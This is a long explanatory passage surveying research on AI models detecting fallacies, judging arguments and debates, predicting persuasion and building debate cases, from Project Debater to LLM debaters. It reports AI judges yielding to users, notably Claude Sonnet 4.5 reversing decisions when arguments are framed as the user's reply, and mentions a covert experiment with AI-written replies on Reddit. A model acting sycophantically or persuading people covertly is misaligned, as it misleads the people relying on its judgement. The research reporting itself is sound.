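Citing an expert is often a good way to argue, but it becomes a fallacy when the person cited has no relevant expertise. A program might learn to label every argument that cites someone an "appeal to authority" and still do well on a benchmark, if the benchmark contains hardly any good arguments that cite someone. Two annotators checked 183 items that four benchmarks had labelled as free of fallacies, and found only three good arguments that used the same pattern as one of the fallacies. The rest included off-topic remarks, bare opinions, fragments and arguments of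 other kinds.

Singh and colleagues therefore had an AI model write the missing examples. For each fallacious comment in CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments on news stories, the model wrote two good arguments on the same topic, one using the same pattern as the fallacy and one using a different pattern. If the original comment cited a television chef in support of free buses, the first new argument might be based on a transport economist's view, and the second on the harm free fares could do.

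They then ran a small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa to label fallacies. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments, but 58.9% of the good arguments that shared a pattern with a fallacy. On comments from Reddit, the rate rose from 5.7% to 62.0%. When arguments had a different pattern from the original fallacy, the classifier gave them the name of the fallacy that matches their own pattern 85.9% of the time, and the name of the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. So it had learned to recognise patterns, such as an appeal to an expert, but could not tell a good use of a pattern from a bad one.

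Some of the AI-written arguments may have been flawed and therefore flagged correctly, so annotators who didn't know the classifier's verdicts checked the ones that shared a pattern with a fallacy. The gap remained among the arguments they confirmed as good. Three LLMs not trained on these benchmarks showed the same tendency. At the council meeting, a fallacy detector of this kind would probably flag the transport economist as well as the chef.

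The answer key is also a problem, because people often disagree about which fallacy an argument commits. The bus argument could be a hasty generalisation (it relies on one city), a false cause (the rise may have had another explanation) or a weak analogy (the cities differ). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that accepts only one will mark the other two wrong.

Researchers usually measure such disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

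κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two annotators agree on 80% of items and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Benchmarks handle the disagreement in different ways. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), annotators chose one of five fallacies or "none", and when no label had a majority, the researchers used the choice of the annotator who agreed most with the others overall. This gives each item a single answer but hides the cases where annotators were split. *ForEx* (2026) allows several labels for each statement and adds a label when at least half of a panel of models assign it, after removing models whose answers are too unusual. That seems better suited to the bus argument, but if most of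 the models share the tendency that Singh and colleagues found, their mistakes will end up in the answer key.

### Asking critical questions

Choosing a flaw from a list is easier than finding one without a list. In the LSAT-style question above, the options pointed to cause. None mentioned the other assumption, that our city resembles the next one, so someone could answer correctly without noticing it.

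Researchers use critical questions to test the harder skill. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed a task in which a model reads a text and writes the questions a reader should ask before accepting its arguments. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) then built a large dataset for this task in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, using 220 real speeches and posts, including parts of the 2016 US presidential debates and online discussions of airline rules. They collected about 22 possible questions for each text, some from the templates that come with Walton's schemes and some from an LLM. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid.

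For the bus argument, "Did anything else change in the next city that month?" is useful because the answer could undermine the argument. "Where exactly does the next city begin?" is related to the argument but unlikely to undermine it. "Does the speaker own a car?" doesn't challenge the argument. Even with detailed guidelines and three rounds of practice, the annotators reached a kappa of only 0.54.

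Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested eleven models, and about 57% of the questions from the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful. Half of the questions from the Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker has for a claim. This can be a good question, but producing it doesn't require understanding the argument.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that followed, in which thirteen teams competed. Each system had to write three questions for each of 34 unseen texts. The winning team had GPT-4o write eight candidates for each text, half of them tied to argument schemes, and then choose the best three. Of the resulting 102 questions, 69 (67.6%) were useful, compared with 44.1% and 52.9% for the organisers' own simple systems. These scores are from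 early 2025, so current models may well do better.

The competition also showed why this skill is hard to measure. The organisers first used software to match each new question to the most similar one on their list and copied its label. By that measure the winning system scored 50.0%, behind another team's 61.8%. It won only after people read the questions that matched nothing on the list and judged 18 of them useful. An answer key made in advance will always miss some good objections, so it will most underrate systems that produce unusual ones.

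Using an LLM as the grader doesn't solve this problem yet. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions directly, without a list to compare them with, agreement with human judgements never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.57 when it only had to match questions to the list. These results suggest that AI-written criticism is hard to check cheaply, though the graders tested were 2024 models.

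The 68% score and the LSAT score of nearly 100% came from tests with different texts, models and marking, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much harder the task is without answer options. A direct comparison would give the same current model the same arguments twice, once with a list of possible flaws and once without.

### Winning a debate and judging one

An AI system may be able to persuade people with arguments it can't assess. To test this, de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected debates involving AI and then asked models to analyse the transcripts. The figures here are from the study's 2025 preprint.

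In 10 of the 51 debates, a person debated ChatGPT. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which was given rules for educational debate that covered when to question, challenge or concede a point. In the other 13, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 debated each other under the same rules. The human debaters picked their own topics, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions. Among those who faced the rule-guided model, 11% (about three people) said they had changed their minds.

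Audiences changed their positions more. de Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio and played them to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, the listeners reported their own changes of mind, and there was no control conversation, but they suggest that the models could sustain a debate well enough to sway some people.

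In the second half of the study, five professional annotators picked out the arguments in the transcripts. They judged whether each argument gave reasons for its claim, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether they made the conclusion more likely. They also scored each argument's strength and named a winner. Four models then did the same task with the same instructions: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek-R1.

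The annotators agreed closely with each other about the arguments, with an average kappa of 0.86. The models' kappa with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question, and the best average was only about 0.3. GPT-4o gave the same answer as the annotators 81% of the time on whether the reasons were consistent. Its kappa on that question was about 0.6, because the annotators mostly chose one label, so a model could often match them by chance, and kappa corrects for this. All four models too often said that an argument gave no reasons when the annotators had found some.

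The models' verdicts also often conflicted with their own scores. Human annotators named the side they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 35% of the time. The models named the AI debater as the winner in 62% of debates, while the annotators did so in 37%. This comparison deserves less weight because the annotators often disagreed about who had won (kappa = 0.41).

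De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates and that successful argument may not require understanding. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it seems. They used different models as debaters and judges to avoid favouritism, so they never showed that any one model could win a debate and then fail to analyse it. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 also often ignored the required answer format, which suggests that some of the errors came from trouble following long, complicated instructions.

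DeepSeek-R1's results provide some evidence for this. The model also took Ku's exam and answered all 50 logical-reasoning questions correctly, so it can tell whether a premise supports a conclusion, at least in a short, tidy passage. It did badly at picking arguments out of a long, informal debate and scoring them consistently.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models, so it isn't clear whether they close the gap. The indirect evidence is not very encouraging, but it is dated. GPT-4.1, which is newer than all four judges, had its lowest ArgBench average (0.48) on tasks that involve rating the quality of arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that even the strongest model it tested agreed only slightly with people about which messages change minds, though that concerns persuasiveness, not argument strength.

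## Predicting which arguments will persuade

To test predictions about persuasion, researchers need arguments whose effects are already known. Many use ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it in at least 500 characters and invite strangers to change their mind. A poster who is persuaded replies with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains why. The forum holds thousands of arguments that worked, alongside others that failed with the same person. Models predict these outcomes only slightly better than chance.

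### Winning and losing replies

In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues compiled a dataset of more than 20,000 discussions from the forum. They paired each challenger who won a delta with a losing challenger from the same discussion who had used similar words. The task is to predict which of the two won, so guessing is right half the time.

They measured similarity by dividing the number of words two replies share by the total number of distinct words in the two replies, ignoring common words such as "the". If one reply about buses uses "fares, riders, cost, tax" and another uses "fares, riders, cost, parking, traffic", they share three of six distinct words, so the similarity is 0.5. Replies matched this way usually make roughly the same point and differ more in how they make it.

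Tan and colleagues tested their programs on 807 pairs from the final months of the data. A program that used only the number of words in each opening reply was correct about 60% of the time. Counting all the words the challenger wrote in the exchange raised this to 66%. For opening replies, measures of word overlap with the original post worked better than word count, at 65.1%. Winning replies took a smaller share of their content words from the post, perhaps because the challengers raised points the poster hadn't considered. Winning replies also contained more links and calmer language.

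Tan and colleagues make no causal claims, and these results don't show that adding words or links to a reply would make it more persuasive. Someone with a better case may have more to say. The two replies in each pair share a post and a rough topic but differ in author and timing. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win as the tenth, and early entrants won more often even among people posting on the forum for the first time. Frequent challengers also won more often. Their success rate didn't rise as they gained experience, so they may have been more persuasive from the start. A model that picks the winner may be detecting a practised writer.

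The posters are also unusual because the forum asks them to accept that they may be wrong, unlike a resident who comes to a council meeting to oppose free buses. Even so, about 70% of the busier discussions ended without the poster awarding a delta. When Tan and colleagues asked people to guess which of two posters would be persuaded, their guesses were no better than chance.

The dataset has been a standard benchmark since then. Researchers later ran a covert experiment on the forum with AI-written replies, and OpenAI used material from the forum in its own persuasion tests.

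### Asking readers which argument is better

Other datasets rely on readers' opinions of an argument instead of a change of mind. In 2016 Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych asked people which of two arguments was more convincing, and many later projects have copied the design, because choosing between two arguments is easier than giving each a mark. Researchers can then turn the choices into a ranking. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each argument a score γ such that

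probability that readers prefer argument i to argument j = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ).

If one argument for free buses has a score of 3 and another has a score of 1, readers should prefer the first 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. The computer finds the scores that best match all of people's choices.

"Better" can mean several things, however. Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues proposed a division in 2017 that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes as the one researchers most often adopt:

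- **Logical quality** depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
- **Rhetorical quality** is how well the argument persuades its audience, which depends on the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and the order of the points.
- **Dialectical quality** is how far the argument helps to settle the disagreement, for example by answering the main objections.

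Logical quality is close to what we have called argument strength, and rhetorical quality is close to persuasiveness. A speech about a grandmother stranded at a bus stop might score well on rhetorical quality but badly on logical quality. It would also score badly on dialectical quality if it ignored the cost of free fares.

People apply these standards inconsistently. Three of the researchers behind the division scored 320 posts from debate websites on 15 aspects of quality. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports that their agreement, on a measure that corrects for chance like kappa, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Ordinary readers disagree too. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people chose the same argument as more persuasive only 56% of the time.

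Models seem to predict fairly well compared with such inconsistent readers. In the same study, a model agreed with the majority of readers 72% of the time, though this isn't directly comparable with the 56% because individual quirks partly cancel out in a majority. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used online debates with recorded votes and found that models matched people at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The combined predictions of several models were better than people's.

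*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nearly 14,000 comparisons covering all three kinds of quality. The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a kappa of 0.49 with the human choices. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the model and how much from the person.

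### Scoring replies by strategy

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models predict persuasion better when they have to answer narrower questions first. The study used five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the 807 ChangeMyView pairs from 2016.

Labruna and colleagues first showed models two replies and asked which was more persuasive. The models tended to choose the second reply regardless of its content, so the researchers had them rate each reply separately from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings.

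Their own method uses a model to check a reply for six persuasion strategies, one at a time. The strategies are attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the topic, oversimplifying, using loaded or confusing language, justifying a statement and calling on the reader to act. For each strategy, the model writes an analysis of how the reply uses it and then gives a score from 1 to 10. A reply saying that only freeloaders want free buses, for example, should get a high score for attacking a reputation.

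Averaging the six scores is the simplest way to combine them, but it assumes that every strategy helps equally, so more distraction always counts in a reply's favour. Labruna and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 2,746 other pairs to learn how to combine the scores.

| Method | Share of pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Opening reply's word count (2016) | About 60% |
| Opening reply's word overlap with the post (2016) | 65.1% |
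| Rating the reply alone | 53.8–56.7%, depending on the model |
| Rating the reply with the original post | 59.0–62.0% |
| Average of six strategy scores | 60.6–62.8% |
| Network trained on the strategy scores | 61.3–64.5% |

The trained network beat each model's best plain rating by one to four percentage points. With 807 pairs, chance could move any of these figures by about three points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The largest gain was with o3, which also had the highest accuracy.

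None of the five models clearly beat the 2016 predictions based on word count. If the models saw the challengers' later replies as well as the opening ones, they should be compared with the 66% achieved on full exchanges using length alone, and they did slightly worse than that. Much of what decides whether a poster awards a delta, such as the poster's mood or who replied first, may not be in the text.

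Apart from any effect on accuracy, the strategy scores are useful because they show which strategies a model detected. On 536 news articles in which people had labelled the same strategies, the scores matched the labels better than answers to a direct yes-or-no question did (F1 of 0.72 against 0.66).

Labruna and colleagues also tested the method on ratings that readers gave on a seven-point scale after reading an argument. The network's typical error was 0.82 points, compared with 1.44 for the better of two simple prompts. But the network had trained on other ratings from the same dataset and the prompted models had not, so part of the improvement may come from having learned what ratings are typical.

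### Models standing in for the audience

A model can play the role of the person hearing an argument instead of rating the argument. If this worked, a campaign could test a thousand versions of a leaflet about free buses on simulated residents before printing one.

Asking a language model what convinces it is an unreliable way to predict what will sway its answers. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes an experiment in which models answered a question after reading two paragraphs that supported opposite answers. The researchers recorded which paragraph each answer agreed with, then asked the models whether they found each paragraph persuasive. The paragraphs that the models called persuasive were often not the ones that had swayed their answers.

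*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* makes the most direct comparison with real changes of mind, using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Eight models each played the original poster, read one reply and said whether it had changed their view. GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.18. Half the replies had persuaded the poster, so this kappa means GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time. The true figure could be a little higher, because some replies counted as failures may have persuaded the poster after further discussion.

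The models and the posters were both more likely to accept long replies and replies with links. Posters also favoured replies that brought in new content, while models favoured those that stayed close to the wording of the post. Models gave more weight than posters did to expertise and personal experience, and less to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but 24% of simulated ones, although there were only about 60 such replies. The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, so polling several of them wouldn't remove the errors they share.

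Small changes to the instructions also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers told them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted persuasion less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's total error rate barely changed, but its main error switched from accepting replies that had failed (37.6% of its judgements) to rejecting replies that had worked (38.2%).

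Giving a model more information about a person doesn't seem to be enough for it to predict what will persuade them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models simulated each human participant. They were given the participant's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality survey answers, along with the comments the participant read. The comments moved the real participants slightly towards more balanced positions on average, but the models struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed.

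Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tried to build a better simulation of a person being persuaded. They first had GPT-5 try to persuade people in the US. In most of the experiments, participants re-rated their belief after each of GPT-5's messages. About half of the people whose ratings they traced barely changed them. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reversed the change, a pattern that surveys taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown.

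Their simulator keeps a record of the persuadee's beliefs in a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements with probabilities attached and rules for how one affects another. Suppose a simulated resident thinks there is a 50% chance that free fares attract riders. If they do, the resident is 80% likely to support free buses, and if they don't, 20% likely. The overall probability of support is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

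Now a persuader mentions that ridership rose just as much on the old lines. An LLM picks out this point and judges which belief it affects and how strongly. A fixed rule then raises that belief to, say, 70%, and support becomes

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Finally, an LLM writes what the resident says next. The actual networks covered 27 debate topics, averaging between three and four supporting beliefs each.

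When GPT-5.4 rated transcripts for how human the persuadee seemed, the network scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80 and an ordinary prompted LLM scored 65. These scores only measure human likeness as judged by another model. A harder test compared the simulators with 76 people who had discussed one topic and reported their related beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in matching a real person's beliefs was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the ordinary LLM. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs gave a larger error, 0.151, probably because people vary a lot and a middling guess is often closer to a given person's beliefs than someone else's answer is. Moore and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

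The network's advantage was clearer when the persuader was bad. One persuader only repeated that the statement was true, or that it was false. On a 100-point scale, this persuader moved the ordinary LLM persuadee about 8 points more than GPT-5 did, but moved the network about 7 points less. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments shifted the ordinary LLM by less than one point, while the repeated sentence shifted it by 89 points.

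Such faults can change which persuader seems best. The repeating persuader ranked above four of the five leading models when the ordinary LLM was the audience, but below all five when the network was. A developer who trained a persuader against the ordinary LLM might therefore end up with one that repeats slogans. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model should be less prone to this problem, because it learned from conversations with real people.

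### Models as legal judges

When a model makes the decision itself, its reactions to arguments matter even if a person would react differently. Some people have proposed using LLMs to help decide court cases, or even decide them at first instance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the advocate's quality affects such decisions.

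Suttle and Lillis chose 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably decide the case either way. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 set-ups as judges, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win.

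The advocates appeared on either side at random, so no advocate consistently had the better case. If the arguments made no difference, each should win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n.

If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points away from an even split.

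All 20 judges were persuadable. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairings. In the most lopsided pairings, the range was 63% to just over 90% overall and about 66% to 79% for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

A judge can get a low score by guessing as well as by judging the case independently. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when set to reason as little as possible. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, 58% of its decisions changed, so it was apparently close to guessing. When given an argument from only one side, it abandoned its earlier decision 82% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only about 10% of the time, which suggests that it was relying on its own view of the case.

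Swapping the order changed at least 11% of each judge's decisions. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer about 10% of the time even with no arguments to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at most 5% of the time, but swapping the order reversed 16% to 18% of its decisions.

With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched sides more often in conversation. It switched in 11% of trials when it read an argument against the party it had favoured, and in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier decision and presented the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

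The advocates' ability to sway a model would matter less if the better advocates were supplying better law. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against themselves, giving one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judging models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where those models consistently placed it. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard for assessing the models' judgments.

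A good judge should be open to argument, and in a hard case a better argument may rightly decide the outcome. But if courts used these models, two people with the same facts could get different results because one had a better AI system to write their argument, or because the court's software presented the other side first. Suttle and Lillis say that how much influence an advocate should have is partly a political question. They did not test the same arguments on experienced human judges, so we don't know whether a human court would be harder to sway.

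## Systems built to argue

A system that builds its own case has to find or write arguments, choose among them, put them in order and answer the other side. The best-documented attempt from before LLMs is Project Debater, which IBM began developing in 2012, after building computers that won at chess and *Jeopardy!*. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes each of its components. These are a good guide to the separate tasks involved, which are harder to distinguish in a modern system, where one model may do nearly all of them.

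### How Project Debater built a speech

Project Debater and its human opponent received the topic, or motion, 15 minutes before a debate. Each side then gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute reply and a two-minute summary.

The system took most of its material from about 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM had split into sentences and indexed in advance. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021), a tutorial by the project's leader, Noam Slonim, and other IBM researchers, gives examples of the system's search patterns. One pattern looks for a word such as "research", then "that", then the topic, then a word with a positive or negative tone. For the motion that gambling should be banned, this finds a sentence in which researchers warn of gambling's "potential for harm". Neural networks then ranked the sentences by how likely they were to be relevant claims or evidence.

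A sentence can mention the topic and a statistic without being evidence for either side. Suppose the motion is that blood donation should be compulsory. A study finding that donors have 88% less risk of heart attack and stroke counts as evidence, but a report that students give 80% of a country's blood doesn't. Using the heart study as evidence assumes that giving blood lowers the risk, but healthier people may simply be more likely to donate. The published pipeline has no step that checks such assumptions.

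The system also had to work out which side each sentence supported. One method that the IBM team developed gives a value of +1 or −1 to three things: the motion's attitude to its subject, the claim's attitude to its own subject, and whether the two subjects go together or conflict. Take the motion "we should make buses free" and the claim "fares are a burden on poor families". The motion favours free buses (+1), the claim is negative about fares (−1), and fares conflict with free buses (−1), so

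(+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1,

and the claim supports the motion despite its negative tone. A mistake here would have the system arguing for its opponent. The version used in 2019 therefore accepted a piece of evidence only if two separate programs agreed on its side.

A second source was a store of reusable arguments, which people had written or edited. For example, if the motion is to ban something, the other side can often argue that a ban will create a black market. In an interview for Amer's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim pointed out that this doesn't work for every ban, since nobody would expect a black market in internet cookies. The team therefore labelled 689 motions with the themes that applied to them and trained a program to do the same for new motions.

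To prepare its replies, the system listed claims the opponent might make and paired each with a response. It then transcribed the opponent's speech and checked which listed claims came up. In a debate on telemedicine, for example, it might pair the claim that remote care is worse with the response that comparative studies found no difference in how patients fared. The stock response to the black-market argument was that it "should not stop us from doing what is right", which barely addresses the argument. If the opponent said something that wasn't on the list, the system could give little more than general replies triggered by words such as "harmful".

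Finally, the system removed repetitive arguments, grouped the rest by theme and fitted them into a template. For a speech on banning trans fats, the themes might be mental health, fertility and children's health. Another 62 routines smoothed the wording, for instance by identifying a quoted person as an economics professor. Across 78 test motions, about 42% of the words came from the newspaper search, 27% from the store of arguments, 14% from the replies and 18% from stock phrases.

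Templates sometimes failed badly. The system could sensibly present adoption as a welcome alternative to surrogacy, but Slonim's examples of failures include global cooling as a welcome alternative to global warming, and homicide as an alternative to suicide "which has some advantages".

### The debate with Harish Natarajan

IBM's best-known demonstration took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Harish Natarajan, a former European universities debating champion, argued against. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) reports how the audience voted:

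| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For subsidies | 79% | 62% |
| Against | 13% | 30% |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% (the remainder) |

The debate was judged by which side gained more support, and Natarajan won by a wide margin. But when asked who had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, 58% of the audience chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan.

These results are compatible because the two questions measure different things. Project Debater cited studies linking preschool to better health, higher incomes and less crime. Natarajan said that subsidies often end up as giveaways to middle-class families, who probably send their children to preschool already, and that other programmes would do more about poverty. A listener could learn a lot from the studies, believe them all and still agree with Natarajan about where the money should go. In Toulmin's terms, Natarajan challenged the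 warrant, which more data about the benefits of preschool couldn't defend.

The audience's starting positions also favoured Natarajan. Since 79% already supported subsidies, Project Debater could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over 87%. This explains why Project Debater would struggle to gain votes, but not why it lost so many.

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) analysed 119 earlier debates by the same host. Among people who had taken a side, the winners gained an average of 10.3 percentage points. By that measure, support for preschool subsidies fell from 79 ÷ 92 = 86% to 62 ÷ 92 = 67%, so Natarajan gained about 18 points. Drutman also found that popular positions tended to lose support, but much less so on economic and political topics. Preschool funding is one of these, so the high initial support probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

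Delivery may have mattered too. TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019) describes the synthetic voice as "far too monotone", and Slonim told Amer that the system concentrated on logic more than emotion. One debate isn't enough to separate the effect of the voice from that of the arguments. The audience was also unusual. It consisted of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers, according to *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019).

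Project Debater had mixed results in two smaller debates in 2018. Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports that Noa Ovadia, an Israeli debating champion, moved about two people in an audience of a few dozen against subsidies for space exploration. In the other debate, Project Debater won over nine people on telemedicine. Slonim said that in almost all its debates, audiences rated it higher than its human opponent for enriching their knowledge, so that advantage seems more typical than the size or direction of any one vote.

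### From chosen topics to a wider test

The 2019 debate showed that a machine could speak on a motion it hadn't trained on and respond to a human opponent without human help. It is weaker evidence of what the system could do with an arbitrary motion. Slonim says the team selected the preschool motion from its test set after assessing the chances of a meaningful debate. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* likewise says that the motions for the 2018 events came from a curated list.

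Slonim and colleagues tested the system more broadly on the 78 motions. For each one, 15 people read opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them and rated them from 1 to 5. Project Debater's speeches scored higher than those of every fully automatic alternative, including a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on debate speeches. Speeches by expert human debaters scored somewhat higher. In another test, people read an opening speech by the system, a human speech against it and the system's reply. They then rated how far they agreed that the system had given a "decent performance", and the average was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions.

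Results on a further 36 motions showed how much the system depended on its archive. It produced an average of 1,496 words on the motions where it scored best, but only 793 on those where it scored worst. The filters that removed irrelevant sentences sometimes left the system with too little material. They also let some irrelevant sentences through, such as arguments about livestock in a debate about increasing the use of artificial insemination.

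These tests covered many more topics than the live debates, but the readers judged the quality of the speeches, not whether their own opinions had changed. Measuring how much the system changed people's opinions on average would have taken many debates and a control group.

### Building a case with a language model

An LLM can do most of these jobs with a few prompts. One of the systems that Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) test in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* still divides the work among several parts. One decides what kinds of reply the debate rules allow, others draft sentences, another picks the most persuasive set, and the last removes overlaps. A second version also searches a collection of political arguments that records which arguments support or attack others, so it can look for an attack when it needs a rebuttal.

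Suppose a residents' group asks an LLM system to argue for free buses (the figures are invented). The system first chooses a position. A one-year trial is easier to defend than a permanent change, because a failed trial would cost less. It then retrieves evidence on both sides. Fares bring in £2 million a year, but collecting them costs £400,000, so the trial would cost £1.6 million, or £32 for each of the city's 50,000 households. One household in five has no car. Ridership rose when a neighbouring city made its buses free. That city also doubled its number of buses, but ridership rose just as much on the lines that got no new ones.

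Next, the system considers what each audience will object to and decides what to put first:

| Step | Audience concerned with cost | Audience concerned with access |
|---|---|---|
| Opening point | A trial costs £32 per household | One household in five has no car |
| Main evidence | The city's accounts, including the savings on fare collection | The rise in ridership on the next city's old lines |
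| Likely objection | "Once buses are free, we'll be paying for ever" | "A free bus once an hour still comes once an hour" |
| Reply | The trial ends after a year unless the council votes to renew it | Passenger counts from the trial would show where the city needs more buses |

The reply about cost is good if the council sets an end date. The reply about access is weaker because, even if it is right, the buses would still be infrequent. For an audience that puts access first, the £1.6 million might do more good if the city spent it on extra buses. A system built to maximise argument strength might therefore change its position, while one built to maximise persuasiveness would keep looking for a reply that sounded better.

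The last job is to answer what people say. If a resident objects that the next city doubled its buses, the system has to recognise which part of its argument this attacks and reply with the figures for the old lines. If those figures turn out to be wrong, it should concede the point or find other evidence. Project Debater could make a specific reply only to objections it had anticipated. An LLM can respond to almost anything, but it can also cite a study that doesn't exist. Most of Project Debater's evidence at least came from sentences published in newspapers.

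Choosing which point to attack is difficult even for people. In a 2020 experiment, Yohan Jo and colleagues trained a language model to find the sentences in an argument that opponents had attacked successfully. Its first choice was right 28.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for people and 18.9% for random guessing.

Developers can also try to make a model more persuasive through post-training, or by giving it details about the person it is talking to. Robinson and colleagues' system gives the speaker a left-wing or right-wing persona, but it uses neither of these methods and doesn't adapt the case to the listener.

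### Testing the arguments that models write

Robinson and colleagues studied whether the debaters who sound most persuasive also win under formal rules. They collected 192 written debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine LLM systems. The systems used three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), each in three forms: alone, with the work divided among several parts, and with the work divided and retrieval added. Of the debates, 144 were between two LLM systems, 36 between a student and an LLM system, and 12 between two students.

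Debaters could make a claim, question one, ask for reasons, give reasons, concede or withdraw. They lost if they conceded their opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own, and a debate that ran too long was a draw. Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters by these results and call this ranking logical persuasiveness. For a second ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of short excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements in all. Robinson and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn both the debate results and the judgements into scores.

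The readers' ranking put all nine LLM systems above all 13 students. The ranking by debate results was more mixed:

| Debater | Rank by readers | Rank by debate results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, divided work and retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, divided work and retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student whom readers liked best | 10 | 20 |
| Student with the best debate results | 15 | 1 |

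Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and formal argumentative strength. The two rankings do differ, but the LLM systems did fairly well on both. Their average rank by debate results was 8, compared with about 14 for the students, and no LLM system finished below 14th.

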